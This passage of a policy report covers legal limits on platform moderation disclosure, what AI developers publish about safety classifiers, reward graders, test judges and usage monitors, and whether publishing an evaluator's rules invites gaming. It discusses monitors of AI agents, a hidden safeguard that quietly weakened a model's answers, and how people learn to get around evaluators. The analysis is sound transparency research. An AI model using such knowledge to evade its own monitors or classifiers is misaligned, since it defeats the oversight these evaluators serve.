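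California argued that this was only transparency about a product, and that a company with no definition could report that it had none. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech, but held that its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them are not. Whether a company counts a post about election fraud as misinformation, for example, is a sensitive political judgment. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that these parts of the law would probably fail.

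This reasoning is a serious obstacle to forcing a company to disclose its effective policy. Disclosing an extracted rule such as "remove posts that compare a politician to a dictator" would reveal to the state the kind of information the court wanted to protect. The opinion includes how a company has applied its policies among the things California couldn't make the company convey.

But the court also mentioned less intrusive alternatives, such as requiring a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The court said it was not ruling on whether such a law would be constitutional. For policy extraction, a good sample would be more useful than a set of definitions, but it would also need to include posts that stayed up, and the people who wrote the posts would need protection.

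California settled in February 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* reports that the final judgment, entered the next month, permanently bars the state from enforcing the disputed parts. The state agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News, and said it would enforce the rest of the law.

The rest of the law requires companies to describe how their automated systems enforce the terms and when humans are involved in review. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether this requirement is constitutional. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, law professor Eric Goldman doubts that anyone will benefit from what remains. He expects companies to water down their disclosures and thinks they could still challenge the law as it applies to them. The requirement is worded so broadly that a company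 can satisfy it with a paragraph outsiders can't use.

### New York's two laws

New York passed its Hateful Conduct Law after a gunman killed Black shoppers in Buffalo in 2022. The law requires social media networks to give users a way to report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they respond to reports. The law professor and blogger Eugene Volokh and two platforms that generally avoid moderating sued.

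In August 2025 the Second Circuit found that the law's constitutionality depended on what it required. If a network only had to disclose its moderation policy, whatever that was, the requirement would be like a calorie count and would pass the *Zauderer* test. The disclosure would state an uncontroversial fact, that the company has the policy, even if the policy itself was controversial. If the network had to address the state's own definition of hateful conduct, the law would be unconstitutional. A dissenting judge thought even the first requirement would burden sites that allow freewheeling debate, because they would attract more complaints. The majority replied that users might instead choose sites that suited them and complain less.

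The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court which reading was right, and in June 2026 that court chose the narrow one. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that under this reading, a network could comply by providing a general complaint button and publishing a policy of never removing anything. The dissenters objected that this left hateful conduct out of the Hateful Conduct Law. The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which Mann and Polster expected to let the law take effect.

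The Second Circuit also noted that the law penalises only knowing violations, and wrote that a network could at most be liable for knowingly spreading falsehoods about its policy, not for well-intentioned mistakes in applying it. This standard is fair to small sites, but it gives a large platform little reason to investigate its evaluator, because a company that has never extracted the effective policy can hardly know that its published description is false.

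New York's second law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, took effect in October 2025 and is much closer to the California law. Large companies must publish their terms and report to the state on how they deal with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued again, but this time it lost. Stempel (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*, reports that on 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan held that the required information was factual and uncontroversial, and reasonably related to helping people make informed choices about social media.

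According to Frankfurt Kurnit's later article, *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*, the judge said the result would be different if platforms also had to disclose their rationale for the policies. The New York and California decisions thus both strongly protect platforms' reasons, but they differ on whether reporting on politically charged categories already reveals too much.

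Cronan's ruling may be vulnerable for that reason. It comes from a trial court whose decisions the Second Circuit reviews, and the Second Circuit had used the Ninth Circuit's California ruling as a model for what would make the Hateful Conduct Law unconstitutional. Until an appeals court decides the question, a state that copies the New York law can't be sure it will be upheld.

### Which US disclosures have survived

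A duty to publish existing terms is the most legally secure. X did not appeal the trial court's refusal to block this part of the California law, and the Second Circuit's reasoning supports such a duty. Duties to describe moderation practices in neutral terms are also likely to survive. Requirements to report on categories chosen by the state have so far survived in New York but failed in California. Duties to explain individual moderation decisions are still in dispute after *Moody*.

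A state's disclosure law is harder to defend when the state writes the message itself. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Colorado temporarily blocked a law that required platforms to show minors notices about the alleged health effects of social media. A requirement to disclose an extracted policy would be less open to this objection if the policy described the platform's own behaviour and the state let the platform or an independent tester choose the wording.

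None of these courts had to consider an effective policy that the operator didn't know. Error rates measured against the platform's own rules look closest to the factual disclosures that *Zauderer* allows, since they describe how a service performs without requiring the company to justify its views. A requirement to list extracted rules on contested political subjects would be much harder to defend. However, the neutral duties that courts accept most readily are also the ones a company can satisfy by saying almost nothing.

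The table compares the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Law | What it requires | Who receives it | Deepest layer it reaches | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Terms that explain restrictions and moderation tools | Public | Written policy | No set level of detail about algorithms |
| Article 15 | Yearly or half-yearly figures on accuracy and error | Public | Effective policy, in totals only | Most small companies are exempt |
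| Article 17 | Reasons for each restriction | The affected user | Written policy as applied to one post | Spam, missing contact details, official orders |
| Article 37 | Yearly independent audit | Regulators; edited version for the public | Potentially the effective policy | Only the largest services; confidential parts removed |
| Articles 40, 69 and 72, regulators | Data, access to algorithms and explanations of them | Regulators and their experts | Operative instructions and effective policy | Mainly the largest services; professional secrecy |
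| Article 40, researchers | Data for research on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Potentially the effective policy | Platform can seek changes to protect secrets or security |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explanation of the logic actually applied | The affected person | Effective policy in one case | Mainly significant, solely automated decisions; secrets weighed case by case |
| California AB 587, remaining parts | Terms, and a description of how automated systems enforce them | Terms to the public; reports to the state | Operative instructions, in general terms | Companies with revenue under $100 million; reporting on the six categories permanently blocked |
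| New York Hateful Conduct Law | A policy on responding to reports | Public | Written policy | Only knowing violations; a policy of removing nothing complies; back before the Second Circuit after June 2026 |
| New York Stop Hiding Hate Act | Terms, and reports on moderation of listed categories | Terms to the public; reports to the state | Written policy and totals of actions | Large companies only; upheld by a trial court in August 2026 |

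## What do AI developers disclose about the evaluators in their safety pipelines?

AI developers publish a lot about how their chatbots should behave, but much less about the evaluators that enforce this. Most platform law concerns users' posts and barely affects these evaluators, so much of the disclosure has been voluntary. The most detailed sources are system cards, long safety documents that developers release with new models. A developer usually runs four kinds of evaluator:

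| Evaluator | What it judges | What leading developers publish about it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Users' requests and the model's replies | Blocked subjects, a general description of the system, how often it triggers |
| Reward models and graders | Answers the model gives during training | The principles the finished model should follow |
| Judges in safety tests | Answers and actions in tests before release | Scores, and sometimes the judge's identity or instructions |
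| Monitors of use | Conversations, accounts and the actions of AI agents | That the monitoring exists, and totals of bans and appeals |

### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. Both explain how a model should weigh things like honesty, users' instructions and the risk of harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to rank possible answers for training. The constitution is therefore probably the closest public equivalent to a written policy for Anthropic's training evaluators.

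But a grader that scores millions of answers needs more specific instructions, such as whether an answer that leaves out an uncomfortable fact should lose more points than one with a small error. The card's section on training describes no reward models or grading rubrics. It says that paid workers help by choosing between answers, but it doesn't include their instructions. Principles in a constitution can conflict just as criteria in a rubric can, and Pan and colleagues showed that a judge may settle such conflicts in ways its output doesn't explain. Two reward models based on the same constitution could therefore have different effective policies.

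OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully reflect the document. The Spec is useful as a standard for criticising a model, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves, and it is a poor guide to refusals that come from a separate classifier.

### Classifiers and their false positives

Anthropic sells two versions of its strongest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic describes its classifiers in unusual detail, possibly because they account for most of the difference between the two products.

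According to the September card, Fable 5.1 blocks harmful cybersecurity requests in two stages. First, a probe examines the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a conversation) and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

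The card also states that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more common among attackers. Because the rule is specific and comes with a reason, a security researcher can plan around it and argue against it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives users a shorter account, listing four restricted areas: offensive cybersecurity, much dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities ("distillation"), and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier AI. It also warns that the classifiers read files, search results and Claude's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

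The figures on false positives are less informative. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most of the affected users could still be harmless. If 1,000 users had one session each, the safeguards triggered in 40 of those sessions, and only one user wanted to cause harm, at least 39 of the 40 affected users would be harmless.

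Anthropic wouldn't count all 39 as false positives, though. In the September card, a false positive is a use "the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends to block a lot of legitimate work that could also help an attacker. If the classifier blocks a virologist developing a vaccine, it may be working as Anthropic intended. The false-positive rate could be low even if the product were nearly useless to virologists, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. A developer that publishes a false-positive rate should also publish how often it blocks legitimate users on purpose.

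*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. Unless the company had become willing to accept more risk, most of the earlier blocks must have been unnecessary by its own standards. Such a large change only two months after the model's public release also shows how quickly a description of an evaluator's behaviour can go out of date.

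The September card says that Fable 5.1 should have significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. It also reports that the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in one cybersecurity test. A classifier that blocked everything would also catch them all. More usefully, Anthropic sampled real requests that asked for help finding vulnerabilities, had a language model grade them, and reported that Fable 5.1 blocks defensive requests less often than Fable 5.

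Anthropic clearly has more detailed figures. Its help page says it charges users for some requests that it blocks before Claude starts to answer, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories where Anthropic says false-positive rates are lowest. Anthropic would have to measure the rates to compare them, but the help page doesn't give them. Users who pay for blocked requests have a particularly good reason to want those numbers.

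### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it notified users if its cybersecurity or biology safeguards had a weaker model answer instead. Its safeguard against frontier AI development could deliberately weaken Fable 5's own answers, for example on infrastructure for training large models, without notifying users. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, which described the safeguard as "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

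AI researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included both opponents of Anthropic's closed models and safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

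Anthropic gave several reasons for the restriction. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, Anthropic adds that it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips. These reasons explain why Anthropic would restrict the requests, but not why it would hide the restriction. It may have expected a hidden block to be harder to get around.

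Flagged requests now visibly go to an Opus model, and developers who use Claude through its API receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also recorded in the card's changelog that it had rewritten its description of the safeguard. Without that entry, someone who read only the current version might not learn that the safeguard had once been hidden.

This case is unusual because Anthropic had published the policy but concealed the individual verdicts. A researcher who got a poor answer would probably have blamed the model or her own prompt. She couldn't have reported a false positive, although Anthropic had warned that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers. Outsiders couldn't have extracted the effective policy either, because they would have needed to see the verdicts. Even with visible verdicts, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, outside test scores can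 become outdated because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. The company had recently announced that it would reroute conversations in moments of "acute distress". But in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". This rule is much broader and could cover a widow asking for help with a eulogy.

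Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), published the following month, again gave acute distress as its example of a sensitive conversation.

OpenAI also rerouted some users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex after cybersecurity checks. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said the company planned to add notifications, so rerouting had begun before they were in place. OpenAI now lists messages that users may see, including one that says a request needs "additional safety checks". Its developer documentation says the API safeguards act when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", but OpenAI does not tell customers how close they are to a threshold.

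### Monitors, bans and appeals

Other evaluators look for patterns across a user's conversations or monitor what AI agents do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection against cyber abuse: training the model to refuse, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline threat detection. OpenAI also monitors every external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic's September card reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has replaced Opus 4.6 as the model in its main offline monitor. Naming the version is a small but useful disclosure, because changing the model changes the monitor's effective policy.

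Anthropic publishes half-yearly ban totals in *System Trust and Reporting*. The table compares the latest figures with those for the previous half-year. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
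| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose about eightfold, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have banned a different mix of accounts. The totals don't show which of these happened, partly because they combine bans made for very different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported country. An evaluator that wrongly flags people for planning cyberattacks is a different problem from one that misjudges their location.

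If every reversal corrected a real mistake, and the appeals concerned bans from the same period, at least 0.37% of the 2026 bans were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That figure is probably far too high, since people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Having people review a random sample of bans would give a much better estimate.

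Anthropic's figures on child safety are more specific. It made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images, 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown images, and 193 were other kinds of report. Readers can therefore see how much the classifier contributed, but not how often it was wrong. The three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

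### Judges in safety tests

System cards also depend on evaluators for many of their results. In ExploitGym, a test in the September card, an AI agent has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The agent must first capture a secret code, which a program can check, and an AI judge then decides whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. Anthropic discloses that the judge is always the model being tested, so readers can consider whether it might favour itself. Anthropic also says that the judge was validated against attempts that experts had examined.

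ExploitBench, another test in the card, uses programs for all its grading. The grading code for such a test is close to a full statement of the evaluator's policy, because the program does what the code specifies. An LLM judge's prompt reveals much less about how the judge will decide.

Some judge instructions are public. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models that includes the criteria its judge uses, and the June card uses Petri to compare Claude with other developers' models. Outsiders can rerun such a test or change the criteria to see how much the scores depend on them, which they can't do when all they know about a judge is a score in a system card.

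Weng and colleagues propose a standard form for disclosing such details, called a Judge Card. Developers would report the paper's Policy Invariance Score and its components, the exact version of the judge, the date of the audit, the number of repeat runs, and how software reads the judge's answers. Such details can greatly affect the score. For example, the treatment of malformed answers alone accounts for the wide range in Gemini 3 Flash's score.

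### gpt-oss-safeguard and open guard models

A developer can disclose much more by releasing the evaluator itself. Meta has done this with Llama Guard, whose documentation lists its categories of harm, and Google has done it with ShieldGemma. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes both models as trained to label text by reasoning from a policy the user supplies. The weights are public, and the licence lets anyone use and modify them.

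A company that runs a chatbot for household advice might write a policy that allows questions about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but prohibits instructions for gassing someone. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents one implementation, in which software puts the policy in the model's instructions and gives the model the text to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies and ends its reply with "SAFE" or "VIOLATION". A question from someone who wants to clean a bathroom safely should get "SAFE". If it gets "VIOLATION", the company can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again.

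OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. But classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, TechInformed notes. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures look worse than they are because the test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right.

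Open weights let outsiders run the evaluator on any number of items without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can test whether the verdict changes when they delete a rule or swap one group's name for another. They can also keep a fixed version so that other researchers can repeat the test years later. Open weights make the evaluator's policy much easier to extract, but someone still has to run the tests, because nobody can read rules from billions of weights.

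The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard don't reveal which policy a company supplies, what threshold or routing rule it adds, or whether it has retrained the model. They also don't reveal how OpenAI moderates its own products. A platform that announced only that it uses gpt-oss-safeguard would have disclosed little about its effective policy. The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, but testing the public model can't establish how the internal one behaves under OpenAI's own policies.

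The visible reasoning also may not show how the model reached its decision. In experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, a guard model cited the right clause and then largely ignored it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* therefore goes too far in saying that the reasoning lets developers see how the model reached each decision. A developer can use the reasoning to form a hypothesis about the verdict, then test it by changing the policy or the text.

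### California, New York and the European Union

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these disclosures, mainly for the most powerful models. The table lists what the main rules require and what developers may withhold.

| Rules | Documents that may cover evaluators | Who receives them | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
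| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same, from January 2027 | Public, with some filings to the state | Largely the same |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test methods and results | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Officials must protect confidential information |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model | The AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | Summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

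SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to check both. Their report on each new model must summarise the assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that redacts these documents must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

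SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons is clearly relevant, so a developer would have to explain its general approach to such safeguards. But the law doesn't expressly require the developer to disclose the classifier's prompt, threshold or false-positive rate. It mainly addresses catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and wrongly blocking a virologist doesn't meet that definition.

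New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the amended act adds little about evaluators. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the act and sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must document what a model is "designed to optimise for", which should include at least a general account of what its training rewards. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation criteria, metrics and results. The Commission can demand access to a model and have independent experts test it, but it is less clear whether this power always covers a separate guard model running alongside the main one.

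Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. It requires more detail, including the principles a model should follow, the subjects on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. Signatories also have to give the AI Office random samples of inputs and outputs from their most important tests. The public has no right to these samples, but with enough of them officials could check a judge's scores themselves, which they couldn't do with the judge's prompt alone.

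Anthropic describes its compliance with the California law and the EU code in one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. None of these rules clearly requires developers to tell users when an evaluator has weakened an answer. Anthropic had already disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card before users complained. Consumer protection law might protect users more if a company sells access to one model and quietly supplies something worse.

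Some features of AI assistants also fall under platform law. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai and describes how Anthropic and its outside search provider block links to illegal content.

### Federal purchases of "unbiased" AI

The US government obtains some disclosure through its purchasing rules. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Guidance issued that December by the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card or something similar, information for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies can ask for more when they need it, such as how the vendor trained the model and tested it for bias.

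Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

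The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. Suppose a reward model learned from its training data to give slightly higher scores to answers that favour one party. The vendor never chose this, so it could honestly say that it had not intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, and its prompt and specification would show no sign of one. An agency would need test results to find the bias, preferably from matched questions about both parties. It would also have to decide what counts as neutral, which may change greatly from one administration to the next.

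These disclosures go to the agency and aren't automatically public. They could still have a wide effect if vendors decide it is simpler to publish one set of documents for all their customers.

### Outside review under confidentiality

Confidential review lets outsiders examine material that a developer won't publish, such as classifier prompts, thresholds, logs and users' conversations. Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of its models, including some without harmlessness training, and uses the evaluators' findings when deciding whether to release a model. Confidential access can reveal more than a test of the public product, but readers have to trust the reviewers' account of evidence they can't see.

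Trust in an outside review depends partly on what the reviewers may publish. The September card reproduces an assessment in which outside testers stated the limits of what they had examined. They also suspected that staff had overestimated how much an earlier model improved staff productivity. An outside review is more credible when the developer publishes such disagreements. It would also help to know who paid for the review, what access the reviewers had, and whether the developer could remove anything from their report.

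The reviewers' questions matter as much as their access. The external safeguard tests in the September card are part of its robustness work, which examines whether attackers can get past the classifiers. The virologist would want someone with the same access to measure how often the classifiers block people like her.

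## Does publishing an evaluator's policy make it easier to game?

Publishing an evaluator's policy can make gaming easier, but how much easier depends on the kind of rule, and companies that cite the risk rarely measure it. Gaming means changing the evaluator's input to get a better verdict without changing the thing the evaluator should measure. There is little direct evidence from AI moderation, and most of the useful evidence comes from online communities and from banks, whose American regulator refused for years to publish the full models it uses to test them.

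### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for an evaluator that guards against rare but severe harm. Almost nobody asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, so a description of what its classifier misses would be useless to nearly every user. But it could be decisive for someone who does ask, because that person needs to succeed only once and can share what they learned.

Publication is also hard to reverse. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) opposed publishing the US central bank's models for testing banks, warning that there was no way to "un-disclose" them until they changed materially. A company that keeps its evaluator's policy secret can still publish it later, but one that regrets publishing has to change the evaluator, and retraining may not fix the weaknesses that publication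 exposed.

Attackers can already find an evaluator's gaps by trial and error, but each attempt takes time and risks a ban, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests specifically to disrupt coordinated attempts. A published list of gaps would spare attackers that time, risk and expense.

These arguments are much weaker for many of the things operators withhold. Facebook argued that publishing its list of dangerous organisations would help banned groups, and Neumann and colleagues note that volunteer moderators may keep their prompts private out of a similar worry. These worries are reasonable, but they are not evidence of how much evasion publication would cause.

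### Raising the cutoff

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The operator first chooses a rule, and people respond by changing how they appear under it. According to *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022), a person in this model changes as long as the cost doesn't exceed the gain from a better verdict.

Suppose a platform gives every new account a trust score from 0 to 99, and an account needs 60 to post links. Accounts that deserve the privilege naturally score 60 or more. Owners can also raise their scores through cosmetic changes that make the account no more trustworthy. If t is the cutoff, b the value of passing and c the cost of each added point, the owner of an account at x chooses the new score x′ that maximises

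b × 1[x′ ≥ t] − c(x′ − x)

where the bracket equals 1 if the account passes and 0 if it doesn't. An account below the cutoff will therefore climb if its score is at least t − b/c. (If the cost and the gain are equal, assume that the owner pays.)

Suppose accounts that score at least 60 deserve to pass, passing is worth 8 units of effort, and raising a score by one point takes 1 unit. With a public cutoff of 60, accounts scoring 52 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and pass without deserving to. The platform can stop them by raising the cutoff to 68, because even the account at 59 would then need 9 units of effort, more than passing is worth. But now the accounts scoring 60 to 67, which deserve to pass, need 1 to 8 units of effort to do so.

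With one account at every score, accounts spend a total effort of 36 on raising their scores at either cutoff. Raising the cutoff shifts all of that effort from undeserving accounts to deserving ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average effort required of people who deserve a good verdict. At the higher cutoff, the social burden is 36 divided by 40 deserving accounts, or 0.9.

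The burden can also fall unevenly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) compares this to test preparation, which richer families can afford more easily. If each point takes some owners 2 units instead of 1, they can gain only four points. With the cutoff at 68, their accounts at 64 to 67 can still pass, while those at 60 to 63 fail although they deserve to pass.

### When people have to guess

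Secrecy makes it harder to aim for a cutoff, but people often estimate the rule from what happened to others. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error an evaluator makes when people have to estimate its rule instead of reading it, and shows that this extra error can be substantial.

The trust scores show how both sides can lose. Suppose the platform sets the cutoff at 68, expecting people to raise their scores, but keeps it secret, and everyone guesses 63. People with scores from 55 to 62 work to reach 63 and still fail. People with scores from 63 to 67 do nothing because they think they are safe, and they fail too.

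| Cutoff | What owners believe | Undeserving accounts that pass | Deserving accounts that fail | Total cost to undeserving accounts | Total cost to deserving accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | It is 60 | 8 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 68 | It is 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 68 | It is 63 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 6 |
| 60 | They have no idea, so nobody climbs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the platform rejects eight deserving accounts that it would have accepted if it had published the same cutoff, and owners spend 36 without any benefit. The last row is the best of the four outcomes and the one defenders of secrecy hope for. It requires that nobody can learn anything from the verdicts, which is hard to sustain when an evaluator gives millions of them to people who talk to each other.

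The model can't show which row describes a real platform. It also assumes that people calculate their costs and benefits exactly, but many users of a social network will never read its rules, let alone calculate whether to bend them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) restates this standard version of the model before developing one with more realistic behaviour.

### Gaming and compliance

In the example, every change was cosmetic, but people can also respond to a rule by complying with it. If a platform publishes a ban on threats and a user deletes a threat from his post before sending it, the post gets a better verdict because it is better, which isn't gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that an operator who wants to reward improvement has to know which features cause the outcome it cares about and which are only correlated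 with it.

Rules about the harm itself are fairly safe to publish, since the easiest way to satisfy them is usually to avoid the harm. Rules about a proxy, something that tends to accompany the harm, are riskier to publish because people can change the proxy and still cause the harm.

Exams show that disclosing how work is graded can improve the work but can also make the grading easier to game. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade law exams, cites evidence that students do better work when teachers use grading criteria to give them feedback. Those criteria describe skills, such as spotting the legal issue and applying the rule to the facts. But the review also cites evidence that grades rise with length and legal jargon. A student who learned this about her examiner could try to raise her grade by writing a longer answer, without knowing any more law.

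Written policies mostly describe harms, while a trained classifier's effective policy also includes many patterns that are proxies for harm. Publishing an extracted policy is therefore riskier than publishing the community standards, and we can learn little about that extra risk from rulebooks that have already been published.

Some people who work around an evaluator are doing nothing wrong. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes activists who put time and effort into editing posts that automated tools would otherwise remove. The edits don't change whether the posts deserve to stay up, but they let the activists be heard. The woman who called her dead cousin "shaheed" would be in the same position if she learned which word caused the removal and replaced it. An operator that counted her as an evader would overstate the harm of disclosure.

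### What happened when communities posted their rules

The best field evidence on publicising rules comes from r/science, a Reddit community with about 13 million subscribers at the time. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), Matias reports an experiment that displayed the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. When the rules were displayed, newcomers were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and newcomer participation rose by 70% on average.

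Matias's result would be surprising if showing people rules mainly helped them evade enforcement, but there are three reasons not to apply it directly to an AI evaluator. The rules were already public, so the experiment tested the effect of making them more visible, not of disclosing them. They were also norms of conduct, and the announcement didn't describe how any filter worked. Finally, Matias measured compliance by whether moderators removed a comment, so a newcomer who had learned to hide a violation would have been counted as compliant.

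Higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean less work for moderators either. Suppose that without the announcement, newcomers would have posted 100 comments and 50 would have broken the rules. If the announcement increased the number of comments by 70% and lowered the violation rate to 42%, about 71 of the 170 comments would break the rules.

Explaining individual removals also seems to help. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for automated systems. The study was observational, so moderators may have given explanations mainly to users, or in communities, that were less likely to have later removals anyway.

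### Private filters and coded language

Moderators on Reddit also run filters that ordinary users can't inspect. The main one, AutoModerator, acts on posts that match conditions the moderators have written. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), and some said they kept the conditions private because they expected people to work around them. These moderators knew their communities well, so their judgment deserves some weight, but they had no comparable community with public conditions to check it against.

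Wikipedia starts from the opposite presumption with its edit filters, which automatically check changes to articles and can warn an editor or block the change. Under the English Wikipedia's guidelines, filters should be public unless there is a reason to hide them, such as a persistent abuser who could study the filter and get around it. The decision to hide a filter therefore depends on who it targets. A filter for common beginners' mistakes can be public because beginners aren't trying to defeat it.

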